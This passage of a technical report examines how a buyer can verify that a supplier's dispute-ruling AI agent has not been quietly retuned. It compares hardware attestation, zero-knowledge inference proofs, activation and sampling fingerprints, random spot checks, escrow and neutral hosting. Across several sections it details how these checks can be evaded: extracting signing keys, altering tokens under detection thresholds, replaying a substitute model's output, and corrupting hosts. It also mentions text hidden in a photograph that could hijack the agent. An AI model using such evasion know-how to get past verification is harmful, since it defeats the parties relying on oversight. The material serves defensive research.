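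The most troublesome assumption is about who physically holds the machine. Confidential computing usually protects a customer from the company hosting its software, but under the delivery contract the suspected party may also hold the machine. A supplier with the server in its own building can open the case, connect equipment to the memory and take months to do it. Duddu and He, Chen and colleagues, and Abdollahi and colleagues all exclude hardware attacks from their threat models, including side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing. Researchers have published many attacks on TEEs, and Intel and AMD have said that some of those requiring physical access fall outside what their products are designed to stop.

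Chen and colleagues note that side channels mainly threaten secrecy, but can also undermine the correctness of results if they expose the secrets used for verification or authentication. For the buyer, the most important of these secrets is the signing key. A supplier that extracted it could sign a report that looked valid for any ruling from any agent, and the buyer might trust that report more than the supplier's word.

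The supplier can reduce this worry by renting a confidential machine from a large cloud company. The supplier then has no access to the hardware, and a physical attack would require the cloud company's help. The attestation report alone may not show where the chip is, so the buyer should ask the cloud company to confirm that the machine is in its data center. Having a neutral party own the machine would reduce the worry further.

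Cheating is also less attractive when it requires breaking a chip's security. If the average dispute costs $2,000, charging the buyer the whole cost in one dispute out of ten saves the supplier about $104,000 a year. A delivery company would need specialists to extract the key, and one of them might reveal the attack. The same attack could be a minor expense for a state.

The buyer should therefore keep sending test disputes and scoring its real rulings, though less often than it would without attestation. These checks use only the rulings, so a stolen key doesn't defeat them. If the attestation reports match the baseline but the share of fair rulings falls well below 95 percent, the buyer has reason to suspect a broken TEE, false delivery records or repeated runs.

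Attestation also can't force a principal to use its delegate. A contract requires the supplier to carry out the attested rulings. But a state that announces how an AI system will respond to border incidents can attest every part of the system, then switch it off during an incident and let its generals decide.

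## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation

Some evidence about a ruling doesn't depend on trusting the computer that produced it. The supplier can attach a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced the ruling, which the buyer can check without having the weights. The supplier can also save a compact record of the computation, called a trace, so that someone who holds the weights can later repeat all or part of the work and compare the result with the trace. Producing a proof takes far more computation, but checking a trace requires the supplier to show its weights to a checker.

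### What a zero-knowledge proof of inference establishes

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual setup for proving inference. The public statement consists of the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), the input, the output, and a commitment to the weights. The weights themselves stay private.

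The supplier sends the ruling with a proof, and the buyer runs a short program to check it. Apart from a negligible chance of error, the program accepts only if some weights match the commitment and, in that architecture, produce that output from that input. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

The buyer also has to check that the commitment matches the one the supplier announced, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) includes in its protocol. A plain hash of the weight file usually won't work for this check, so the baseline should record the commitment in the proof system's own format.

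### Checking a sum without seeing every term

Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Running a model consists largely of such sums, in which the computer multiplies weights by inputs and adds the results. For example, if the weights are 1 and 2 and the inputs are 5 and 7, the prover claims that 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

1. The two weights lie on the line a(t) = 1 + t, which gives 1 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. The inputs lie on b(t) = 5 + 2t.
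2. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, g(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 10, and computes g(10) = 275.
5. The prover reveals a(10) = 11 and proves that this value fits its commitment to the weights. The verifier computes b(10) = 25 itself and confirms that 11 × 25 = 275.

A prover who claimed 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8t + 2t², which gives 285 at t = 10. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes only if the verifier picks one of those points. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving language model inference, the verifier's random numbers come from a set of about 2^124 values. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds, each halving the number of terms. The prover can also derive the random numbers by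 hashing everything it has sent so far, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

Step 5 reveals a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system hides such values with random numbers. Exponentials and similar functions don't fit into sums like this, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes keeping the tables small by splitting large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

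### The model has to use whole numbers

These proofs work with exact arithmetic, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits vary between servers. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same output for the same input. Solberg's version and the original had the same most probable token at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text collection. Its scores on a knowledge test and a set of math problems were within 1.7 points of the original's for the two models he compared.

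The supplier would have to use the whole-number version for real disputes, because a proof about that version does not cover rulings the original produced. The buyer's baseline sample should also come from the whole-number version, because the two versions may decide close cases differently.

The arithmetic in *Sable* also wraps around at a prime number slightly above 2.1 billion, as a clock wraps around at 12. The proof therefore has to show that intermediate values stay below that prime. Otherwise, a prover could change a sum by exactly that amount and still pass.

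### What proofs cost

zkLLM (2024) was the first widely cited system to prove inference for models with billions of weights. It took 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The proof was about 200 kilobytes. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list the 803 seconds as checking time, but Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, give it as proving time and put checking at about four seconds.

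Later measurements of zkLLM vary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the public code took about 25 minutes for 32 layers on a different type of graphics card.

Progress in 2025 was uneven. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that needed about 44 minutes per token to produce a proof for a 7-billion-weight model. zkGPT, a specialized system, produced a proof for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

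By late 2026, *Sable* could prove a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. For the three models he tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

If each dispute fits in 4,096 tokens, proving a week's 20 rulings would take about half an hour of GPU time and cost $1.28, or $133 over a two-year contract. That is trivial next to disputes averaging $2,000. A company whose agent answers millions of messages a day would find a fortyfold increase in computing much harder to accept. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary high-volume serving.

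A *Sable* proof covers every token of the reply, the point where it stops, and the random choices made in generating it. Those choices come from a seed derived from a number the client supplies, so the supplier can't rerun the announced agent until it rules against the buyer.

However, the proof is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that someone could reconstruct private weights from about 20,000 proofs. At 20 a week, that would take 19 years, but each proof would still reveal something about the weights. The system prompt is part of the input, so the verifier reads it in full. In the delivery contract, an arbitrator would have to check the proofs.

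FlashProve (2026), a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proved about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. It handled texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes.

FlashProve's default setting proves only that one token was the most probable continuation of a text. It does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. The supplier's agent runs at temperature 1, so FlashProve could not confirm that an unusual ruling came from an honest random draw.

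### Proving the version that runs in production

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that work with a model's ordinary decimal arithmetic. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, sampling rule and hidden system prompts. The server runs normally while recording intermediate results, and a separate program later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error.

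If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

Ten samples detect the error 99.9 percent of the time when half of the computation is wrong. Song's guarantee applies only when the wrong fraction reaches a public threshold, which is one half by default. A provider could therefore replace nearly half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

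Song mainly targets a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has run the full computation. The supplier in the delivery contract gains from such a small change. It can run the announced agent honestly and then replace "50" with "70" in the output. The commitment to hidden prompts would help the buyer, but the tolerance would have to be far stricter.

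The method has also had little testing. Song, an independent researcher, needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and he has not finished showing that the version he used keeps secret information hidden.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A checker who holds the weights can rerun the model, but rounding differences mean that even an honest rerun may produce different text. TOPLOC compares large internal values, which rounding affects less, and works as follows:

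1. While the model writes, the server looks at its activations (the numbers its layers pass along) in the last layer before the output. Every 32 tokens, it notes the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial and stores the result, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the whole layer's values for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
3. The checker feeds the finished text, including the prompt, through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the text because the model can process all the tokens at once.
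4. The checker compares the 128 values with its own. It rejects the text if more than 38 differ in rough size or if the finer differences are too large on average.

Ong and colleagues tested this on several models and types of chip. Honest reruns had at most 28 mismatches out of 128. When the server secretly used a longer system prompt, there were at least 67, even when the only addition was "Always praise tacos". A different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect, and a supplier may need only those.

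*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of computers it did not control. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The project could check random batches, pay for valid ones and penalize invalid ones.

TOPLOC does not show which model wrote the text. The supplier could have a retuned agent write a ruling, then feed the ruling to the announced model and save that model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprint would still match, because the announced model did process those words. They call this kind of evidence a proof of "reconstructability".

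### Repeating the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness with Token-DiFR, which checks the random choice of each token. Many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total:

z_i = l_i + T · g_i

Here l_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. If the checker has the seed that generates the noise, it can repeat the draw and record how far the total for the reply's token falls below the highest total. The shortfall is zero if the repeated draw gives the same token.

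Suppose the agent is choosing between "50" and "70" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for which the scores could be 2.2 and 0. If the noise is 0.4 for "50" and 1.1 for "70", the totals are 2.6 and 1.1, so the agent should rule "50". If it ruled "70", rounding could hardly explain the gap of 1.5. If the noise were 0.1 and 3.0, the totals would be 2.3 and 3.0, and "70" would be correct. The checker can therefore tell an unlucky ruling from a dishonest one in a single dispute, which no test of the buyer's share alone can do.

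In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. An increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect, and for one model the method missed it when the checker allowed for several types of chip. The method did detect the increase when the checker used the same hardware as the server.

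The method adds no computation for the server, but the buyer must help choose the seed. A supplier that could choose the seed alone would need about ten attempts to find one that gives "70" in the example.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's activations into a short fingerprint with a random projection. It detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens and sent 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier fingerprinting methods. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check the random draw.

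### Checking only part of the computation

TensorCommitments avoids rerunning the whole model. The server commits to every layer's activations by sending the checker one short value. The checker then picks layers, partly at random, and asks for some of the numbers in them. The server returns each number with a proof that it belongs to the commitment. The checker also recalculates some of these numbers from their inputs and the weights.

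For LLaMA2-13B, which took 10.2 seconds to answer, this added 0.97 percent to the server's time. Checking took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12 percent of the answer time. The checker needs no GPU, while Baser and colleagues found that a TOPLOC checker used 71 gigabytes of GPU memory with the same model.

Their method detected 96 percent of a set of attacks, including altered prompts and weights, and TOPLOC detected 83 percent. Some of these attacks were designed to leave the last layer, the only one TOPLOC examines, nearly unchanged. When the attacker knew how the checker chose its layers, between 4 and 11 percent of the attacks that changed the output escaped detection, depending on how random the choice was. The method does not prove that the whole answer is correct. It also relies on an initial setup whose operator must destroy a secret, because anyone who kept it could forge the commitments.

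*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a similar protocol that opens the activations along one path through the network. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. Here the checker holds only a commitment to the weights, but each proof includes the weights along the path, so many proofs could reveal a large part of the model.

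### What each checker must hold

A TOPLOC checker needs the weights, a GPU that can run the model and the complete input, including the system prompt and all tool outputs. Token-DiFR also requires the seed. A TensorCommitments checker needs the weights and the input but can run on an ordinary processor. Anyone who holds the weights can read the supplier's model, so in the delivery contract the arbitrator would have to hold the weights and the input. The arbitrator could also hash the weights it receives and compare the result with the baseline.

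A *Sable* checker needs no weights, only the commitment, the full input and the output. A FlashProve checker likewise works without seeing the weights.

### Committed weights and described weights

A valid proof shows that some weights matching the commitment produced the ruling, but it does not show that those weights are the model the supplier described. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can pass every such check while misdescribing its model. They suggest adding behavioral audits or trusted hardware, though they consider neither a complete remedy.

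The gap matters less if the buyer only wants to know whether the agent has changed. If the supplier attaches a proof to each of the 200 rulings in the baseline sample, the buyer knows that the committed weights produced them, rather than a fairer stand-in. Valid proofs for later rulings show that the same weights are still in use. As with attestation, though, the proofs would not reveal a rule about large disputes that the supplier trained into the weights before committing to them.

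Anyone can confirm the identity of an unmodified open-weight model by recomputing *Sable*'s commitment from the published file. But the supplier's agent is a fine-tuned copy, so the buyer would need the arbitrator to examine the weights and the training examples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which might eventually show that committed weights came from a stated training process.

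The proof also covers only the model, not the harness that prepares its input, so the checker has to compare the stated input with the committed system prompt, the buyer's own copy of the dispute and the carrier's records. If the agent calls the model several times for one dispute, each call needs a proof, and each call's output must appear unchanged in the next call's input.

### Random spot checks

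Checking every answer may be too expensive for a large service, so the parties can agree to check a random sample. If a checker examines a share s of all answers and the supplier has substituted m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m

This assumes that the checker chooses each answer independently and that the check never fails.

| Share of answers checked | 1 substitution | 5 substitutions | 20 substitutions |
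|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The supplier must not know in advance which rulings the checker will examine, so it should hand over each ruling, with the trace or a commitment to it, before anyone chooses which ones to check. The buyer could choose them using the same combination of hashed secrets and public lottery numbers that it uses to schedule probes. The checked rulings come from real disputes, so the supplier gains nothing by learning to recognize test disputes.

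If a retuned agent handles every dispute, none of its rulings will have a valid proof, and checking 5 percent of them exposes the change after an average of 20 rulings, or one week. If the supplier uses the retuned agent for only one dispute in ten, the average rises to 200 rulings, or ten weeks. The statistical test of the buyer's share takes a little over three weeks to detect a fall in fair rulings from 95 to 85 percent, but it gives only grounds for suspicion. A single failed proof shows that the ruling did not come from the committed model and the stated input, so the contract should treat a failed or missing proof as a breach.

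A low sampling rate, like infrequent probes, offers little protection against a single large fraud. If 5 percent of disputes are checked, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain to make one substitution unprofitable. The contract could instead require a check of every dispute above a certain amount and a 5 percent sample of the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to checks that examine only part of a ruling. If the supplier has changed one token out of 300, a random sample of 20 tokens includes it less than 7 percent of the time. A token-level check should always include the number for the buyer's share.

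### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who must be trusted | Cost | Secrecy of the weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sable* | Nobody, if the cryptography and checking program are sound | Proving takes 41–50 times as long as inference | Leaks gradually | Covered, but the checker reads it |
| FlashProve | Same as *Sable* | 71–93 times as long as the model takes to read the text on an eight-GPU server, according to Song | Hidden | Covered if the proof's input includes it |
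| FlashProve-Next | Same as *Sable* | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-weight model | Designed to hide them | Covered and hidden |
| TOPLOC | The checker | Very little for the server; one fast pass on a GPU for the checker | Checker holds them | Covered, though small edits may escape |
| Token-DiFR | The checker | Nothing extra for the server; one fast pass on a GPU for the checker | Checker holds them | Covered to the extent that it changes the tokens |
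| TensorCommitments | The checker and whoever ran the setup | 0.97% of inference time for the server, 0.12% for the checker | Checker holds them | Covered by sampling |

The costs come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them mean much.

Two rival states are unlikely to agree on a checker to hold the weights of a system that handles border incidents, so they would have to use zero-knowledge proofs. But the input would probably include intelligence reports that neither state would show the other. The responding state would then need a proof that hides part of the input, as Song's design does for system prompts, and its rival could not tell whether the hidden part was true.

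## Placing the delegate with a neutral third party

Attestation and proofs make the agent's behavior easier to check but leave the agent under the supplier's control. The parties can also reduce that control by giving a third party a copy of the agent, the running system, or a key needed to change the agent. This arrangement, called custody, has four main forms.

| Arrangement | Who runs the agent | What it prevents | What the supplier can still do |
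|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit of weights and configuration, opened only in a dispute | Supplier | Losing, denying or rewriting the announced version | Run a different agent |
| Neutral host | Third party | Changing the agent without notice | Corrupt the host, or ignore the agent's rulings |
| Joint control, where a change needs keys from both sides | A machine that neither side controls alone | Changing the agent without the buyer's consent | Ignore the agent's rulings |
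| Reference copy with inspections | Supplier | Changes still in place when the inspector looks | Change the agent between inspections |

### Sealed deposits and software escrow

Software customers have long relied on source-code escrow, in which a developer deposits a sealed copy of a program's human-readable code with an independent agent, who gives it to the customer if a specified event occurs. The customer can then maintain the program without the developer. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from one such agent, lists insolvency, the end of support, a material breach of contract and failure to update the deposit among the usual events.

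The buyer in the delivery contract wants to know how the supplier's announced agent would have ruled, not to run it, so the deposit should go to the arbitrator in a dispute. This may also make the terms easier to agree on. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) says release events are often the most contentious point in escrow negotiations, and a supplier has less to fear from an arbitrator holding its code than from a customer holding it.

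Suppose 12 of the last 80 rulings were unfair. The arbitrator loads the deposited agent, reruns each of the 80 disputes 50 times, and finds that the agent rules unfairly about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, 12 or more unfair rulings out of 80 would occur in about one in 1,600 such periods. The buyer's evidence is much weaker, because its February sample of 200 rulings is consistent with a true rate as high as 9 percent, and 12 or more would then occur in about one in 19 periods.

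This works only if the arbitrator can get the deposited agent running, and the record of software escrow is discouraging. Iron Mountain, a storage company that used to be a large escrow agent, reported that 66 percent of deposits were incomplete and 92 percent needed further input from programmers (*Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification*, 2009). Its *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives a higher incomplete share, over 76 percent of the deposits sent in for analysis. The company sold verification services, so it had a reason to publicize such figures.

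Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that escrow was necessary, partly because escrow agents rarely had to release a deposit. That objection matters less here because a deposit can deter undisclosed retuning without anyone opening it, as long as the supplier expects the arbitrator to be able to use it.

The escrow agent should therefore rebuild and test the delegate on arrival, then seal it. The internet's domain-name system has a comparable routine. Companies that register domain names for the public must deposit certain records and can use a designated escrow agent free of charge, according to *Accredited Registrars*, a page from ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names. For the registries, which keep the master lists of names, ICANN (2007) described an intake in which the agent checks each file's format and completeness, decrypts it to confirm its origin, and then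 destroys the decrypted copy so that the agent can't read the data again.

The supplier can also prevent the escrow agent from reading the deposit. It encrypts the files and splits the key into two shares. One share is random, and the other comes from comparing the key with the first share bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the key is 1011 and the random share is 0110, the other share is 1101. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key. The arbitrator could hold one share and the buyer the other, while the escrow agent holds only the encrypted files, so neither the agent nor a thief who broke into the vault could read them.

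### How a neutral host works

A neutral host runs the agent itself and sends each signed ruling to both sides, so the supplier can't run something else, as it could with only a deposit. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a small-scale version built for a different purpose, testing private models on private data. A trusted third party receives the model from one side and the test questions from the other, runs the test and publishes the score. The platform runs nothing unless both sides agree.

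**Intake.** The supplier sends the baseline's eight entries to the host. The host hashes each one, recomputes the Merkle root and compares it with the root in the contract. It also records the type of chip it will use, because switching chips can change some of the delegate's answers.

**Acceptance tests.** The host reruns the 200 test disputes and compares the results with the February sample. Because it holds the agent, it can also run much larger tests than the buyer could. If the supplier proposes a new version, the host can collect 10,000 rulings each from the old and new versions. It could detect a rise in unfair rulings from 5 to 7 percent more than 99 percent of the time, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. At three seconds a ruling, this takes about 17 hours on one machine. The buyer would need about 61 weeks of real disputes to detect the same change.

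The host can also read the system prompt, so it would find a rule there that applies only to disputes over $200,000, but it probably wouldn't find such a rule if the supplier had trained it into the weights.

**Access.** The buyer submits its disputes directly to the host, so the supplier can't remove a photograph on the way. The supplier can read rulings but has no login that lets it change anything. No employee of the host should be able to install a file alone.

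**The change log.** Every change gets an entry with its date, the person who requested it, the reason, and the old and new hashes. O'Hare's proposal for a shared decision rule links such entries in a chain, where each one includes the hash of the entry before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1) ‖ entry_n)

If the host rewrites entry 5, the hash of every later entry changes, so a buyer who has saved the latest hash will notice. The host could still keep one log for the buyer and another for the supplier, so the buyer and supplier should periodically compare their latest hashes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of tamper-evident log for agents from different organizations, with each participant signing the records of its own agents' actions. They note that a signature proves only that the signer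 vouched for the record, not that the action took place.

The baseline allows 14 days' notice for changes to tools and the harness, and ends the announcement if the weights or prompt change. If a host runs the tests, the parties could instead require seven days' notice for every change except an emergency. For example, a supplier that wants its agent to treat claims without photographs as unproven would give seven days' notice.

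| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, June 1 | The supplier uploads the new prompt and its reason. The host logs the hash and tells the buyer that entry 2 will change. |
| Tuesday, June 2 | The host tests both versions and reports that unfair rulings rise from 5 to 9 percent, almost all of them on claims without photographs. |
| By Sunday, June 7 | The buyer can accept the change, ask the arbitrator to read the new sentence, or give notice to leave. |
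| Monday, June 8 | The host installs the new prompt unless the arbitrator has suspended it. The old version still decides every claim filed before this date. |

The last rule stops the supplier from stalling claims until the new version takes over.

A notice requirement tells the buyer about retuning but doesn't forbid it. A buyer that has dropped its other suppliers can't replace this one in seven days, so it may have to accept the new prompt. Such a buyer needs the power to block a change, or a much longer notice period.

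**Emergency fixes.** Someone might discover that text hidden in a photograph can make the agent award the sender the full cost. Waiting seven days to fix this would give people time to send more of these photographs. The host could install a fix immediately, notify the buyer the same day, and remove the fix after seven days unless it passes the normal procedure.

The host can stop the supplier from disguising retuning as an emergency by running the old version alongside the new one during those seven days and sending a dispute to a human whenever the two disagree. Random sampling alone would make them disagree often. If each version splits costs evenly 90 percent of the time and otherwise favors each side equally often, two independent rulings differ 18.5 percent of the time, or in about four of the week's 20 disputes. Using the same random numbers for both versions would reduce these disagreements.

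**Return or destruction.** When the contract ends, the host returns the files and deletes its running copy. It should keep the log, and a sealed copy of each version until the deadline for contesting old rulings has passed. The supplier can't verify that the host deleted everything else.

### Joint control

Under joint control, the supplier and the buyer both sign the hash of each new file, and the update program installs the file only if both signatures are valid. If the supplier alters the file after the buyer has signed, the hash no longer matches and the program rejects it. Whoever owns the computer could remove this check, so joint control also requires a neutral host or an attested machine.

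Requiring both the supplier's and the buyer's keys gives the buyer a veto, which it could misuse by refusing to sign an urgent fix until the supplier lowers its prices. The usual remedy is to give the arbitrator a third key and require any two of the three. The supplier and arbitrator could then override the buyer, but the buyer would see both signatures. The third key also allows the agent to be maintained if one side loses its own.

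*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes enforcing outside control through the chips an agent runs on. The agent would run only while it had a signed license with a computing limit and an expiry time. The people affected by the agent would decide on each renewal by contributing money for or against it. To favor broad support over wealth, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each would therefore outweigh one objector who gives 36, by 100 to 36.

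In a simpler version, the buyer could sign a new license every four weeks, and the agent would stop if the buyer stopped signing. This helps a counterpart that would rather have no agent than an altered one. It would not help a state that relies on its rival's AI system to respond to border incidents with restraint, because letting the license lapse would remove the restraint. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from their proposal, which is a mathematical model that nobody has yet deployed.

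### Slot machines

Slot machines are a close precedent for quiet retuning. The casino owns the machine and profits if it pays out less, while players see only the results of their own bets. Nevada requires a minimum theoretical payout of 75 percent of the money wagered, and regulators must approve a machine's software before casinos use it and again when it changes. Gaming Control Board inspectors can visit a casino unannounced and compare the program in a machine with the approved version. This is the fourth arrangement in the table, a reference copy with inspections.

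The rules also require notice. When Nevada allowed casinos to change games from a central server, it required a machine to stand idle for about four minutes before a change and to display a message about it for roughly another four. This is much shorter than a week, but a player can walk away from a machine at any moment.

An inspector who compares files detects any difference, however small, so deterrence requires far fewer inspections than it does with test disputes. In the inspection game, the buyer had to probe in about 38 percent of periods to deter a rise in unfair rulings from 5 to 7 percent, because a probe with test disputes catches that change only about one time in eight. If an inspector always catches it, inspecting in about 5 percent of periods is enough.

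Such inspections did not prevent all cheating. In 1989, Nevada regulators accused American Coin, which operated video poker machines around Las Vegas, of using programs that withheld the largest jackpots. The company lost its license. A few years later, Ron Harris, who helped check machines' software for the Gaming Control Board, tampered with the inspectors' test equipment so that it installed a hidden program in the machines it checked. The program made a machine pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. The police caught him in 1995, after an accomplice won a suspicious keno jackpot in Atlantic City.

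A supplier can evade inspection more easily than a casino. Casino staff would have to open a machine to restore the approved chip, but the supplier could restore the announced files while the inspector was logging in. The inspector therefore needs standing access to the server and must be able to check the files in use without warning. Custodians already handle the necessary credentials. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* provides for the deposit of logins to the developer's cloud accounts, although these logins are meant to keep the service available if the developer fails.

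### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has reviewed and tested them. The laboratory then compiles the reviewed source code into the software that counties will install, a step called the trusted build. Election officials can hash the software on their own machines and compare the hashes with those of the certified build. Each state decides whether to require this certification.

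A certified reference helps only if someone compares it with the software in use. In 2003, a California audit found that the voting-machine manufacturer Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties using its equipment. Diebold might have had no dishonest purpose, since companies patch software constantly, but the counties had been running elections on that software.

Certification also discourages updates, because a modified system may have to go back to a laboratory, which takes time and money. In 2019, the Associated Press reported that the great majority of US election jurisdictions were using Windows 7 or older, a few months before Microsoft was to end free security updates for Windows 7. A hosted agent could become similarly outdated if the parties made changes too hard, so the host needs a fast route for genuine fixes.

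### Custody for AI systems today

Escrow companies now sell services for AI. Codekeeper offers to hold a customer's models, deployment settings, prompts, agents and workflows in storage that nobody can edit, for $599 a month plus a $499 setup fee, according to its sales page *AI escrow*. It copies the material daily and checks it monthly. For $1,019 a month, it also performs up to four test rebuilds a year. Escode offers an AI escrow that covers weights, training settings and hardware requirements.

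Both companies designed these services for customers who fear losing their provider. The usual release events are insolvency, an end to support or a breach, though Codekeeper lets the parties agree on others. Daily copying keeps the deposit up to date, so if the supplier retuned its agent on Monday, the next copy would contain the retuned agent. The buyer would need the contract to fix one version as the reference and preserve the dated copies that came after it. Codekeeper's daily copies could then provide useful evidence of when the agent changed, as long as the supplier deposited the agent it was running.

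Neutral hosting for a counterpart's benefit seems to be rarer still, and no established service appears to hold or run a negotiating agent on behalf of the party it negotiates with. Several companies host models for customers who want privacy. Tinfoil (2026), for example, describes running models in protected hardware that checks every read of the weights against a published hash. A third party could use such a service to reduce how much both sides must trust its staff. Reid and colleagues recommend shared testing environments and population-wide monitoring for groups of organizations whose agents deal with each other, but they exclude cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules.

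Hosting the delegate with a third party slows it very little. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on about 5,000 questions. It took 0.053 seconds per question on a trusted third party's machine and about 1 percent longer in protected hardware. A cryptographic method that lets the two sides run the model together without revealing the weights or questions to anyone took 12.3 seconds per question, about 230 times as long, and required nearly 200 terabytes of communication. The fastest such methods also assume that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, which the buyer doubts.

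### How custody fails

#### A corrupt or compromised host

A host can change the delegate as easily as the supplier could have. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that customers of a company hosting an open-weight model cannot know whether they are getting the claimed model or a modified substitute, and a buyer who places the delegate with a third party has the same worry about the host.

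An escrow company that hosts the agent for $599 a month earns about $7,200 a year from the contract. Retuning the agent could save the supplier about $104,000 a year, so the supplier could offer a bribe worth many years of fees. The main deterrents are the host's legal liability and the risk of losing its other customers. The contract should make the host liable for much more than its fees. Mezrich found escrow agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity deficient.

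Splitting a neutral host's fees equally would give neither side more influence over it. Escode, by contrast, says developers usually pay for setup and customers pay the annual fee, so that protection continues if the developer runs short of money. Both sides should also have the right to audit the host, as ICANN (2024) has with the escrow agents in its own system.

Insiders can also leak what they are guarding. In 2021, Tina Peters, a county clerk in Colorado, let an unauthorized person copy the hard drives of her county's voting system, and images of them later appeared online. A jury convicted her in 2024. The host's owner may also change. Iron Mountain sold its escrow business in 2021 after nearly 25 years, according to Espach in *Iron Mountain's software escrow*, a page from a competitor. The contract should let either side move the agent if that happens.

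The buyer can limit the host's power by continuing to score real rulings. Two hosts could also run the same agent with the same random numbers, and a ruling would count only if both produced it. One corrupt host could then block rulings but not alter them. The hosts would need the same type of chip and would have to make inference reproducible, which slows the model.

#### Jurisdiction

A court or security service can order a host to hand over files or change a system, and may forbid the host to tell the other side. A company dealing with a foreign supplier could choose a host in a third country, but two rival states would find few countries that both trust and neither could pressure. If each state had one of two matching hosts, neither government could alter rulings alone, but either could switch off its own host during a crisis.

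#### Theft of the weights

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. The delivery agent's weights have limited value to anyone else because it is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, but the weights of a state's most capable system would be far more tempting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a system's weights to a few sites and protecting them against insiders in ways another party can verify. Drawing on earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, it warns that security able to withstand the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

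A sealed deposit is easier to protect than a running agent, because the decryption key can be split so that the files stay unreadable until a dispute. A host that runs the agent has to decrypt its weights, though protected hardware can hide them from the host's staff.

#### Models the principal rents

A supplier that rents its model from a provider has no weights to hand over. Codekeeper tells customers that they cannot deposit the weights of such a model, only what they have built around it, such as prompts, settings and any fine-tuned versions they own.

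The host could still hold the account with the model's provider and send the requests itself. The supplier could then no longer edit the prompt or switch models unnoticed, but the provider could still change or retire the model. Giving the host only the account's password would not be enough, because a supplier that still owned the account could reset the password. The provider might also serve as host, since it already runs the model and has no stake in who pays for damaged crates. However, the supplier is its customer, and OpenAI chose to end its own service for storing customers' prompts.

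#### Bypassing or overriding the hosted agent

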